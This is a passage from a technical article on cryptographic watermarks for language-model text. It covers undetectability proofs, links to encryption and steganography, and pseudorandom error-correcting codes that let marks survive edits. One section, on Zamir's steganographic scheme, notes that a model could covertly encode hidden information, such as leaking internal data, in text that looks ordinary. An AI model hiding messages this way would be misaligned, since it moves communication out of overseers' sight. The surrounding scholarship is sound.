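The detector described so far needs the start of the response, because the seed is there. But people often copy only part of a response. In their slides, Christ and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes propaganda with disclaimers before and after it. Anyone spreading the propaganda would cut off the disclaimers.

A second version therefore renews the seed as it goes. The software samples the first block of text without a watermark and uses it as the seed for the second block, then uses the second as the seed for the third, and so on. A block ends when it has collected (2/ln 2) · λ√ℓ bits of empirical entropy, where ℓ is its length so far. In the 2024 version of the paper, the software numbers positions from the end of the latest seed, so the detector can recompute them without knowing where in the response the excerpt came from.

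An excerpt is enough to detect the mark if it contains two complete consecutive blocks, one to supply the seed and one to carry the mark. To be sure of containing both, it needs about 11.5 · λ√L bits of empirical entropy, twice the earlier requirement, where L is now the length of the excerpt.

Detection also takes more computation, because the detector must try every start and end for the seed block and every end for the marked block, up to L³ combinations. For a text of 10,000 bits, a straightforward search takes about 170 billion PRF evaluations, compared with 50 million for the first version.

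The false-positive bound rises to L³ · (4/5)^λ. At λ = 128 and L = 10,000 bits, this is about 0.39, which is too weak to protect against false accusations. Raising λ to 217 lowers the bound to about one in a billion but increases the entropy requirement by the same factor as λ.

Both versions depend on an intact seed. If someone changes one word of it, the detector computes entirely different numbers for the text that follows. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, credit Christ and colleagues with the first scheme that is undetectable in this sense. They note that it works even when the average token carries only a small fraction of a bit, but requires large blocks of text to remain unchanged.

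### Why an outsider cannot tell

The proof of undetectability first replaces the PRF with a truly random function R and shows that an outsider could learn almost nothing in that case. It then shows that putting the PRF back makes no noticeable difference.

Suppose the software uses R. It samples the opening of each response normally, so the opening has the same distribution as in the original model. If the resulting seed r is new, the values R(r, i) are fresh random numbers, and each later bit is 1 with probability exactly p_i(1). The whole response therefore has the same distribution as one from the original model, whatever D has seen in earlier responses. D can gain an advantage only if two responses have the same seed.

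That is very unlikely. The software fixes a seed only when its empirical entropy has reached λ, which means that the model had a probability of at most 2^−λ of writing that opening. The chance that a new response repeats one particular old seed is therefore at most 2^−λ. If D has already seen t − 1 responses, the chance that the next one repeats any of their seeds is at most (t − 1) · 2^−λ. Over q queries, these chances add up to at most about

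(q²/2) · 2^−λ

For λ = 128 and a trillion queries, the bound is about 1.5 in a quadrillion. A 40-bit seed like the one in the slides would be too short for a busy service, since the bound reaches 45% after a million queries.

D can choose its prompts, so it could try to make the seed repeat by pasting in the opening of an earlier response and asking the model to begin with exactly those words. The model may well comply, but the new prompt makes those words almost certain, so they add almost nothing to the running total. The software keeps sampling normally until it has collected λ bits of new randomness, and the seed includes all of it. A rule that used the first 50 tokens as the seed would fail, because D could make the seed repeat this way.

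Suppose that, with the PRF back in place, some efficient D could tell the watermarked model from the original. We could then use D to break the PRF. We take the sealed box from the definition of a PRF, which contains either F_sk or a random function, and run the watermarking software with every PRF query sent to the box. We then let D query the resulting model, and we output D's answer.

If the box contains F_sk, D is facing the real watermarked model and notices the difference from the original. If the box contains a random function, the previous argument shows that D notices almost nothing. D's answers would therefore reveal what is in the box, which the definition of a PRF rules out. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It gives

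advantage of D ≤ advantage against the PRF + (q²/2) · 2^−λ

Both terms on the right are negligible. The proof makes no assumption about the model, the prompts or the amount of entropy in the responses. When a response has little entropy, the software adds no mark, so D has nothing to find. The version for excerpts has nearly the same proof, with blocks in place of openings.

The limit on D's computing time is needed only because the software uses a PRF. If it used a truly random function instead, even a D with unlimited time could detect the mark only after a seed repeated.

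A real program could still reveal the mark in ways the theorem does not cover. The proof assumes the software samples each opening with true randomness. It also treats the PRF's output as a number between 0 and 1 and ignores rounding errors.

### What the proof takes for granted

The remaining assumption is that one-way functions, and therefore PRFs, exist. Nobody has proved this. A proof would also settle a major open question in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A proof of P ≠ NP, however, might not show that one-way functions exist.

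Most experts believe P ≠ NP, but recent results have shifted their confidence slightly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, then raised it a point when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

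Even if some secure function exists, the one an operator's software uses may not be secure. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement in December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, were not affected, but they did not name the algorithms that were, so it is unclear whether any of those could serve as the PRF in a watermark.

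The construction works with any PRF, because the software and the detector only feed it inputs and read its outputs. An operator who learned of a weakness in one PRF could switch to another, and the same proof would apply. However, outsiders might be able to detect the watermark in text already in circulation that was marked with the weak PRF.

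## How does this guarantee compare with encryption and steganography?

Cryptographers used definitions like undetectability long before anyone watermarked a language model. Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides the fact that there is a message. Both define security by a test in which an attacker queries a system and tries to tell two cases apart.

### Chosen plaintexts and chosen prompts

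The usual standard for secret-key encryption is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. The attacker can request encryptions of any messages it chooses. It then names two messages of equal length, say "attack" and "retire", and receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can identify the encrypted message with a probability noticeably above one half.

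The attacker may also request encryptions of "attack" and "retire". A scheme that always encrypted the same message to the same ciphertext would therefore fail, because the attacker could compare the results with the ciphertext they are trying to identify. Aaronson's rule fails the undetectability test for a similar reason. Encryption schemes typically avoid this problem by drawing a fresh random string r for each message, combining the message with F_sk(r), and sending r openly alongside the result. The seed in the watermark by Christ and colleagues serves the same purpose as r. Both methods are at risk if a value repeats, and for random strings of λ bits, the same bound applies to the probability of a repeat.

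Undetectability and the security of encryption can both rest on the assumption that one-way functions exist. IND-CPA requires an encryption of one message to look like an encryption of another, but an eavesdropper may be able to see that both are encrypted. Undetectability is closer to IND$-CPA, which Hopper, Langford and von Ahn define in an early paper on steganography and which requires ciphertexts to look like random bits. A watermarked response must look like a response from the original model. This is harder to achieve because random bits always have full entropy, whereas an attacker can choose a prompt whose response has none. However, the watermark may leave such a response unmarked, while an encryption scheme must let the recipient recover every message.

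The definitions in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) make the parallel with encryption explicit. In the "one-time" game, the attacker sees a single text and guesses whether it is watermarked. A scheme is distortion-free if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. If the attacker can also query the watermarked model as often as it likes, the game is called IND-CPA, as in encryption, but "CPA" stands for "chosen prompt attack" instead of "chosen plaintext attack". A scheme that passes this harder test is called undetectable.

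### The prisoners' problem

Steganography's definition of security is even closer to this guarantee. In a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters. He will put them in solitary confinement if he notices a code, so encryption doesn't help, and they need to hide their plans in letters that look ordinary.

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, turned the puzzle into a cryptographic test. They describe ordinary communication as a "channel", a probability distribution over the next document given everything sent so far. A document could be a letter, a network packet or a pause in speech. The warden knows this distribution and the steganographic method, and chooses the secret message. He then receives either documents that hide the message or ordinary documents from the channel,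 and must tell which he received. Christ and colleagues observe that this definition becomes undetectability if the channel is replaced with a language model.

The simplest scheme by Hopper and colleagues sends one secret bit. Alice and Bob share a key and a counter. Alice draws a document from the channel and applies a PRF to the counter and the document, which gives a 0 or a 1. If this is the bit she wants to send, she sends the document. Otherwise, she draws a second document and sends that one, whatever its bit. Suppose the channel produces a document d with probability P(d). If the PRF behaves like a random function, Alice sends d with probability

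½ · P(d) + ½ · P(d) = P(d)

The first term covers the cases where Alice keeps her first draw, and the second covers the cases where she replaces it. The warden therefore sees exactly the usual distribution. Bob, who can compute the PRF, reads the right bit about three-quarters of the time if Alice's two draws almost always differ. Alice repeats the bit over many documents, and Bob takes the majority of his readings.

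The counter has to change each time; otherwise, one of two equally likely documents could turn up 75% of the time, and the warden would notice. To avoid keeping a shared counter, Hopper and colleagues let Alice start with a run of ordinary documents and compute the counter from them. Christ and colleagues' seed works in much the same way.

Unlike watermarking software, Alice can sample from the channel but can't see the probabilities, so she doesn't know whether the document she drew was one of a million possibilities or the only one. Hopper and colleagues therefore fix the length of the opening in advance and assume that the channel always supplies some minimum amount of randomness. A chatbot's user can easily break that assumption by asking for a well-known speech followed by an original poem. The opening would be the same every time, so the counter would repeat and the poems would be biased.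 Watermarking software has access to the probability of every token, so it can keep a running total of the empirical entropy and wait until the poem has supplied enough.

Access to the probabilities also reduces the computation needed. Hopper and colleagues have a denser scheme that hides b bits in one block of documents, but Alice has to draw about 2^b blocks to find one that encodes her message. They prove that no scheme can do much better if it can only sample from the channel and must work for every channel. Alice can't safely invent documents, because the warden might recognise an invented one as impossible. With t draws, she can choose among only t blocks, which is enough to encode about log₂ t bits. Christ and colleagues' simpler scheme regenerates a response until a keyed function gives b zeros, so it also needs about 2^b attempts. Their main scheme avoids this exponential growth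 by using the probabilities to choose each bit.

The receiver's position is less favourable in watermarking. Bob knows the history of the conversation, but a watermark detector usually doesn't have the prompt.

| | Encryption (IND-CPA) | Steganography | Undetectable watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses | Messages | Secret messages and the history | Prompts |
| What must look alike | Encryptions of two messages | Documents with and without a secret message | Responses from the marked and original models |
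| Sender's view of the channel | Not needed | Samples only | Every token's probability |
| Receiver has, besides the key | The ciphertext | The documents and the history | The text alone |

### A message instead of a mark

*Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends Christ and colleagues' watermark into a full steganographic scheme for language models. The operator gives the software a prompt and a secret payload, and anyone with the key can recover the payload from the response. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the modified model from the original. In one example, a student uses Llama 2 to write an email asking a professor for an easier exam, which the student intends to send anonymously, but the text secretly encodes the student's initials.

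Christ and colleagues mention an earlier steganographic scheme for language models in which the sender and receiver both need the token probabilities, so the receiver has to know the prompt. Zamir's decoder doesn't need the prompt. The software generating the text has the key and the text so far, so it can work out what the decoder would read and correct any errors in the text still to come.

A payload can't have more bits than the response's empirical entropy. If a response consists of 200 even choices between two words, it can hide at most 200 bits, enough for 25 characters at 8 bits each. Zamir's scheme comes within a constant factor of this limit once the entropy is large enough compared with λ. The payload is not very robust to edits.

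Zamir suggests that an operator could hide the user's name, the time or the prompt in the model's output. A model running offline could also leak internal information to whoever later reads its answers. The guarantee that preserves the quality of the text would also prevent users from finding out what information about them the text contains.

### What unlimited computing time would reveal

The one-time pad is an encryption method that is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. The key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. An eavesdropper can try all 16 keys, but this produces each of the 16 possible messages exactly once, so the search reveals nothing about which one was sent. But the sender needs new key bits for every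 message, because anyone who sees two ciphertexts made with the same key can combine them so that the key cancels out, leaving a combination of the two messages.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' secret sequence works like a one-time pad. If its numbers are truly random and the software uses each only once, unlimited computing time doesn't help an outsider detect the watermark.

A fixed key can't protect an unlimited number of responses in this way. Christ and colleagues prove that an outsider with enough computing time can detect any sound watermark. Suppose the key has K bits and the detector flags responses to a certain prompt with probability ε. The outsider collects about 10K/ε² responses to this prompt from the original model and as many from the suspected model, then runs the detector on both sets under each of the 2^K possible keys.

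If the second model is watermarked, the true key will usually flag many of its responses and almost none of the original's. If both models are the original, a key could show such a gap only by chance. The outsider has collected enough responses to keep the chance of a misleading result below about 3^−K for any one key and set of responses, so a false alarm is very unlikely even with 2^K keys to try.

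For a 128-bit key and a prompt whose responses are nearly always marked, about 1,300 responses from each model give the outsider enough evidence to identify the key. Those responses are easy to collect, but there are about 3 × 10^38 keys to try, and it would take about 10^19 years to test them all at a trillion keys per second. The watermark's secrecy therefore depends entirely on the difficulty of the search.

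### Why short or predictable answers must go unmarked

Christ and colleagues also show that if outsiders can't notice a watermark, a sound detector can't reliably find it in responses with little empirical entropy. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the original model gives each of eight answers with equal probability, so each answer has 3 bits of empirical entropy. The eight answers don't depend on the key, so a sound detector almost never flags any of them. The watermarked model could trigger the detector only by giving some other answer, and an outsider would soon notice that.

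More generally, a response with at most t bits of empirical entropy has a probability of at least 2^−t. There can be at most 2^t such responses, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An outsider can send the same prompt many times to the watermarked and original models and compare how often each response appears. If the detector flags a noticeable share of these responses from the watermarked model but almost none from the original, some of them must appear at different rates in the two models. The number of queries needed to find the difference grows exponentially with t. A longer key doesn't prevent this attack, because the outsider never tries to guess the key.

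The minimum entropy a response needs depends on how many queries the outsider can make. With 20 bits, or about a million equally likely responses, a billion queries would return each response about a thousand times. At 128 bits, counting how often each response appears is infeasible. The proof therefore rules out marking short or predictable answers, but it doesn't explain why Christ and colleagues' main scheme needs so much more entropy, over half a million bits at λ = 128.

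### What the guarantee does for quality

Undetectability mainly benefits an operator by ruling out any loss of quality that can be measured efficiently. If the watermark lowered the model's success rate on even one coding problem from 60% to 59%, a single attempt would give a distinguisher an advantage of 0.01, which is far from negligible. The guarantee also covers human judgement if an efficient program could in principle reproduce it.

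The guarantee also covers sets of responses. Zhao and colleagues imagine an image model whose watermark makes it produce only excellent pictures of dogs. A reviewer who saw one picture would find nothing wrong, but the model would be useless for most purposes. A guarantee for single responses could miss this problem. Covering sets matters to anyone who uses a model to produce many drafts or a large set of test data, because their quality depends partly on variety.

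The quality guarantee still holds if the operator publishes the key, as long as the standard of quality doesn't depend on the key. It wouldn't hold for a teacher who ran the detector with the published key and took marks off any essay it flagged.

### Does ordinary prose need it?

Piet and colleagues call indistinguishability "not crucial" for watermarking natural language. They found no perceptible loss of quality with green lists, and the settings they chose lowered the average quality rating by no more than 1%. They also doubt that indistinguishability makes a watermark harder to remove. An attacker who can detect the mark might find it easier to attack, but can remove many watermarks by paraphrasing, without detecting them first.

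The evidence that the watermark preserves the quality of prose is fairly narrow. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, rated 296 book reports, stories and fake news articles. Such ratings can show that an average essay is about as good with the watermark as without it, but not that the watermark is harmless for every kind of prompt or across many responses.

Piet and colleagues call indistinguishability crucial for code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 3 8B passed 17.5% of a set of coding tests without a watermark. With the watermark settings that worked best for prose, it passed 11% with green lists and 11.5% with Aaronson's rule. Green lists also led Llama 2 to make 5–10% more mistakes on multiple-choice questions, while other schemes did not reduce its accuracy on them.

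The result for Aaronson's rule is surprising because the rule leaves each token's probabilities unchanged on average over keys. Repetition within a response is a likely cause, since the hidden numbers came from a window of only three tokens and short sequences recur often in code. Only distortion-free rules that took their hidden numbers from a sufficiently long secret sequence matched the unmarked model on the coding tests. The most efficient of these rules detectably marked just 28% of programs, and only at a high temperature.

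These experiments don't settle whether an operator needs full undetectability. Piet and colleagues use "indistinguishable" for several schemes that would fail the test with many queries. They included Christ and colleagues' method of choosing bits, but derived the hidden numbers from a short window of tokens instead of a seed with enough entropy. The coding results are thus a good reason to avoid distortion within a response, but they don't show that protection across many responses improves quality further.

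Zhao and colleagues make the fullest later case for undetectability. Two of them, Gunn and Christ, also helped invent the first undetectable scheme. They argue that a watermark with only experimental support for its quality is less likely to suit widespread use, because companies test their original models far more thoroughly than researchers test watermarks. They make an exception for Google's SynthID. They also partly answer the point about removal, since undetectability blocks some attacks by preventing outsiders from learning the key.

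Wang and Shang consider none of the earlier undetectable schemes practical. They propose two schemes, one fast enough to test on real models and another with a proof of undetectability that depends on a further cryptographic assumption.

The evidence favours Piet and colleagues' view for a tool that writes only essays. But a general assistant uses the same model to write essays and code, and its operator can't test every use in advance, so a proof that covers every use is more valuable there.

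### What a hidden mark does not protect against

Undetectability lasts only as long as the key stays secret, and a leak would expose the mark even in text published earlier. The distinguisher in the test can't query the detector. IND-CPA has the same limitation, since its attacker can't request decryptions, and a stronger standard covers attackers who can. The test also doesn't cover editing that destroys the mark, or forgery, in which someone makes the detector accept text that the model never wrote.

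The one-time pad shows why secrecy doesn't protect a message from editing. In the earlier example, the ciphertext was 1101. If an attacker flips its first bit, the recipient gets 0101 and decrypts it to 0011 instead of 1011. The attacker has damaged the message without learning anything about it. The pad's proof of secrecy would still hold even if the attacker replaced the whole ciphertext with random bits.

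Encryption systems deal with tampering by adding an authentication code, which lets the recipient recognise a damaged message and reject it. This doesn't work for a watermark, because its owner wants to recognise the text even after someone has changed it.

Hopper and colleagues define robustness separately, with a warden who may alter each document within agreed limits. In their robust scheme, Bob recreates the documents Alice would have sent for a 0 and for a 1, then checks which one the warden could have turned into the document he received. To do this, he needs the history of the conversation and the same sampling program as Alice. A watermark detector that has only an edited essay, without the prompt, can't recreate the original this way.

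## How can a hidden mark survive editing?

The watermark by Christ and colleagues needs an intact seed, and even light editing can spoil every seed in a response. Suppose a seed is 128 tokens long and an editor replaces 5% of the tokens at random. The seed survives with probability 0.95^128, or about one in 700. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, point out that an attacker can swap 5% of the words for synonyms without much harm to the text, and that an honest editor improving the prose will also change a roughly fixed share of it.

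A shorter seed survives more often but makes the mark easier for outsiders to detect. A ten-token seed survives the same editing 60% of the time. But if each token is an even choice between two words, there are only 1,024 possible seeds, and we should expect a repeat after about 40 responses. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes the general trade-off. A scheme that computes each bit from the previous ℓ bits tolerates an error rate well below 1/ℓ, and outsiders can find correlations after about 2^(ℓ/2) responses. To survive a fixed error rate, a scheme must keep ℓ fixed, and then lengthening the key stops improving secrecy.

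An attacker can even break up every passage without rewriting anything by asking the model to insert emojis at random points between words and then deleting them. Christ and Gunn knew of no way to make a seed-based scheme withstand this. They replaced the seed with a new kind of error-correcting code.

### Redundancy that looks random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can repair damage. The simplest one repeats each bit three times, so that 010 becomes 000111000. If one bit in a group of three flips, the recipient can recover the original by taking the majority. But anyone can see that the bits come in threes, and text from a language model steered by such a string would show the same pattern.

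A pseudorandom code (PRC) has to hide its redundancy. Its encoder produces strings called codewords, which an efficient observer without the key cannot distinguish from fair coin flips, however many it sees. With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword even after errors. Like a watermark, the code must also be sound, meaning that the decoder almost always rejects a string chosen independently of the key.

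Standard tools can hide a mark or help it survive errors, but not both. Encryption can produce ciphertexts that look random, but one wrong bit in the random string that accompanies a ciphertext ruins the decryption. Adding an ordinary error-correcting code to the ciphertext fixes this, but the result no longer looks random.

No other watermark design avoids the problem, because the definition counts a model that outputs fair coin flips as a language model, and any robust, undetectable watermark for that model is itself a pseudorandom code.

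### Secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn's main construction uses parity checks. A parity check picks a few positions in a string of bits and requires an even number of 1s among them. The secret key is a long list of such checks. Here is a toy list of four checks, tried on three strings of eight bits:

| Positions checked | Codeword 10111100 | Same, with bit 6 flipped | Random string 01101001 |
|---|---|---|---|
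| 1, 2, 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2, 3, 6 | pass | fail | pass |
| 3, 4, 7 | pass | pass | fail |
| 1, 4, 8 | pass | pass | fail |

The codeword passes all four checks. Flipping bit 6 breaks only the one check that includes it. A random string passes each check half the time, because the bits in the check are as likely to contain an odd number of 1s as an even number. Four checks are too few to be useful, since one random string in 16 would pass them all, but thousands of checks give a reliable count.

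A check fails when an odd number of its positions contain errors. Suppose 10% of the bits are wrong and each check covers three positions. The chance of exactly one error among the three is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or 24.3%, and the chance of three errors is 0.1%, so 24.4% of the checks fail. In general, if a share p of the bits is wrong and each check covers t positions, the share of checks that fail is

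½ − ½(1 − 2p)^t

| Share of bits wrong | Checks that fail, t = 3 | Checks that fail, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 24.4% | 44.6% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 49.7% |
| 30% | 46.8% | 49.995% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bias shrinks quickly as the checks get longer, so each check has to involve few positions. Codes with such short checks are called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes.

With r checks, Christ and Gunn's detector accepts a string if fewer than (½ − r^(−1/4)) · r of them fail. For 10,000 checks, the cutoff is 4,000. A random string fails about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so it has practically no chance of falling below the cutoff. A codeword with 10% of its bits wrong fails about 2,440 of the three-position checks, so the detector still accepts it.

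### Making a codeword

The software needs a new codeword for each response, and every codeword must pass the same secret checks. It makes new codewords by adding strings that already pass. To add two strings, it compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 10001001 and 00100110 both pass all four toy checks, and so does their sum, 10101111.

In matrix form, P has one row for each check, with a 1 at every position the check covers. Multiplying P by a string gives a 0 for each check that passes and a 1 for each that fails. The matrix G has n rows and g columns, and each column is a string of n bits that passes every check, so PG = 0. To make a codeword, the software draws a random string s of g bits, which selects the columns to add together, and computes

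x = Gs + e + z

Here e is random noise that flips each bit with a fixed probability below one half. The string z is also random, but it is part of the key, so it is the same for every codeword.

The noise is needed for secrecy. Without it, an outsider with enough codewords could use linear algebra to show that each new one was a combination of earlier ones, which would almost never happen with random strings. Soundness requires the string z, because a string of all 0s passes every parity check under every key, and without z the detector would always flag it.

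To test a string, the detector adds z again to cancel it, then counts the failed checks. The Gs part causes no failures because PG = 0, so any that occur come from e and from edits.

Christ and Gunn let the number of positions per check grow in proportion to log n. If it grew faster, errors in a fixed share of positions would make the bias too small to detect. If it stayed at a fixed size such as three, an outsider could test every possible check to find the ones that codewords tend to pass. For n = 10,000, there are about 170 billion sets of three positions, few enough for a computer to search.

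### How a codeword steers the text

As before, the software encodes tokens as bits and chooses the response one bit at a time. It now pairs each bit of the response with a bit of a codeword and makes the two agree as often as it can without changing the overall probabilities. Suppose the model gives probability p to the next bit being 1. If p is at most one half, the software writes a 1 with probability 2p when the codeword bit is 1, and always writes a 0 when the codeword bit is 0. If p is larger, it applies the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped.

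| Model's probability of a 1 | Used when codeword bit is 0 | Used when codeword bit is 1 | Text agrees with codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the soup example, the first bit decides between "hot" and the other two words. It is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the software copies the codeword bit. If the first bit is 1, the second bit has a 0.4 chance of being 1. A codeword bit of 0 then always gives "cold", and a codeword bit of 1 gives "delicious" 80% of the time. Averaged over both codeword values, the chance of "delicious" at this step is still 0.4.

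The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the detector can run the code's decoder on the text. It doesn't need the prompt or the model.

The proof of undetectability compares codewords with fair coin flips. If the codeword were made of coin flips, each bit of text would have exactly its original probability, so anyone who could tell the watermarked model from the original could also tell codewords from coin flips. Each response gets a fresh codeword, so the software doesn't need to collect entropy for a seed first, and the mark can start at the first bit.

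Even unedited text disagrees with the codeword in places, which reduces the number of editing errors the code can tolerate. Suppose the noise e flips 10% of the bits, the steering gets 20% wrong and an editor flips another 10%. Multiplying the factors (1 − 2p) for each error rate p gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384, so the overall error rate is about 31%. With 10,000 three-position checks, about 4,720 would fail. That is more than five standard deviations below the count expected for a random string, but still above the proof's cutoff of 4,000. To meet the proof's cutoff at this error rate, the code would need about 1.6 million checks and a codeword with at least as many bits.

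If a response is longer than one codeword, the software starts a new codeword each time the last runs out. An excerpt is enough for detection if it contains one whole codeword's worth of text with enough entropy. Christ and Gunn's first version reused the same random string z for every codeword. They later realised that the text generated from one codeword affects the model's later probabilities, so the errors in the next codeword could depend on the key. Their robustness proof did not allow this, so they gave each codeword its own random string.

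### Two hardness assumptions

For the LDPC code to be pseudorandom, two things have to be hard for an outsider: recognising noisy codewords and finding the hidden checks.

The first is a standard problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Imagine a secret string of g bits. We receive many equations, each giving the sum of a random selection of its bits, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. If all the answers are right, a little more than g equations are enough to solve for the secret. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, the usual method fails, because it adds equations together and the errors pile up. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the noisy answers from coin flips:

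(G, Gs + e) looks like (G, u)

where G is a random matrix and u is a string of coin flips.

An outsider can't recognise the codewords even if they know G. But if G were completely random, the operator couldn't recognise them either. The operator can recognise them because they choose P first and then a G that fits it. The proof therefore also needs this G to look random.

A check that covers t positions corresponds to t rows of G that add up to zero. Under the planted XOR assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random matrix from one with a single planted set of t rows that add up to zero. XOR is the bitwise addition used above. Christ and Gunn need to hide many checks, and they prove that many hidden checks are hard to detect if a single one is.

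They also give a version that doesn't need planted XOR. If G has only about log² n columns, even a random matrix will contain many small sets of rows that add up to zero, so planting a few more leaves no statistical trace. But s then has only about log² n bits, and an attacker could guess it in roughly n^(log n) steps. This version therefore needs a stronger form of LPN, called subexponential hardness, in which no algorithm running in time 2^(O(√g)) can solve the problem for g-bit secrets.

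### Public and secret keys

The software needs only G and z to make codewords, while the detector needs P and z. The operator can therefore publish G and z as a public key and keep P secret. Anyone can then embed the mark, but only the holder of P can detect it, and the codewords look random even to someone who has the public key. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this would suit a regulator, who could hold the only detector while many companies embed the same mark. However, anyone with the public key could also put the mark into text that no model wrote.

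In a secret-key code, the same key is used to embed and detect the mark, so companies that shared a key to embed it could all detect it too. Christ and Gunn sketch a simple code of this type, which shuffles the bits of an ordinary error-correcting code into a secret order and adds noise. They had no proof that the result looks random, and for some codes it doesn't, but the idea later led to stronger constructions.

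### Insertions and deletions

Parity checks tolerate substitutions because changing one bit doesn't move the others. A deletion shifts every bit after it, so nearly every later check uses the wrong bits.

Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by storing each bit of the codeword as the majority in a block of random bits. To store a 1 in a block of five, the software picks at random from the five-bit strings with more 1s than 0s, such as 11010. If the codeword looks random, so does the longer string. After some deletions, the detector divides the remaining bits into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. The new blocks roughly match the old ones, so these majorities agree with the codeword more often than chance, and the parity checks can then detect it.

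This works only if the deletions are spread evenly. It also assumes the text doesn't repeat words too often. Each block has to be longer than the codeword, so the total length grows faster than n².

Golowich and Moitra were the first to let the editor choose where to insert, delete and substitute symbols. They use a large alphabet in which each symbol corresponds to a position in a hidden binary codeword. The detector gets information about the codeword from the symbols that appear, so where they appear in the text hardly matters, and deleting one leaves the evidence from the others intact.

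The construction assumes that local weak pseudorandom functions (PRFs) exist. A weak PRF has to look random only on randomly chosen inputs, and "local" means that each output depends on just a few bits of the input, so errors in the other bits don't affect it. The alphabet has to grow with the security parameter, and each token must carry more entropy as the alphabet grows, but realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*.

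That paper, from December 2025, gives the first code over bits that survives a constant rate of edits of any kind. It starts from a Reed–Solomon code, which represents a message as a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many points. The operator shuffles the positions in a secret order, relabels the possible values at each position with a separate secret scheme, and adds noise. The *permuted codes conjecture* is that the result looks random for a broad class of codes. The detector undoes the shuffling and relabelling, then uses the ordinary decoder.

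This code can tolerate the edits even if the editor knows the key and has unlimited computing time. All the earlier constructions hide a pattern involving only about log n positions, which an attacker can search for in about n^(log n) steps. That is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential time. The new code has no such small pattern, and its inventors think it could resist attackers with subexponential time. However, it works only with a secret key, because anyone who could embed the mark would know the secret shuffling.

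The guaranteed edit rate is also very low for ordinary text. It scales with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy cuts it by a factor of more than 100.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to turn a code that handles substitutions into one that handles edits while keeping the public key and the binary alphabet. The detector first stretches the text with a random walk. At each step, it copies the current bit, then either stays there or moves on, depending on a published random table and the bit it just copied. If two texts differ by a deletion, their walks separate there but tend to meet again, then move together until the next difference. As a result, k edits become about k² substitutions, which the original code can repair.

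Because of the squaring, the number of edits that the code over bits tolerates grows more slowly than the text. If it tolerates n^0.5 edits in n bits, for example, it can handle about 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%), but only about 1,000 in a million (0.1%). The main advance is in the *rate*, the number of message bits per codeword bit. Huang and colleagues reach rates close to 1/2 over bits and close to 1 over larger alphabets, so an operator could hide a long message as well as a mark.

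### Text with little randomness

Robustness also raises the amount of entropy a text must contain. Christ and colleagues' original scheme needs entropy proportional to the square root of the text's length, while the codes above need entropy proportional to the length itself. Golowich and Moitra explain that some such requirement is unavoidable because, if only a tiny share of the tokens involved any choice, an editor could remove all the text's randomness by replacing just those tokens.

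One bit of entropy per token is still a problem for a code that works on bits. If each token takes 17 bits to encode, its single bit of entropy is spread over all 17, and most of those bits match the codeword only slightly more often than chance. Replacing a token also changes several neighbouring bits at once, but Christ and Gunn's theorem assumes that bit errors are random. Christ and Gunn suggest marking only the first bit of each token's encoding. Mazor and colleagues object that this works only if the operator can predict how often the model will use each token, so that the first bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1.

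Their own scheme, from April 2026, applies a binary code to whole tokens. It requires only that a constant share of the tokens have one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary is. Under that condition, the mark can survive random replacement of nearly half the tokens. The replacements may be synonyms or a fixed blank, as long as the editor decides how to replace each token before picking the places at random.

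To handle deletions, Mazor and colleagues must also assume that the prompt is "natural", meaning that the disagreements between text and codeword look like independent random errors. They concede that this is unrealistic for most prose, where neighbouring words depend on each other. With the permuted codes conjecture, they can drop the assumption and allow an editor to choose the edits, but only a very small share of them. Their scheme appears in the proceedings of FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing.

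| Work | Assumption | Errors tolerated | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Subexponential LPN, or LPN and planted XOR | Constant rate of substitutions and random deletions | Bits |
| Golowich and Moitra | Local weak PRFs | Constant rate of any edits | Grows with λ |
| *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* | Permuted codes conjecture | Small constant rate of any edits, even by someone with the key | Bits |
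| Mazor and colleagues | Subexponential LPN | Random substitutions of nearly half the tokens | Any vocabulary |
| Mazor and colleagues | Permuted codes conjecture | Very small constant rate of any edits | Any vocabulary |
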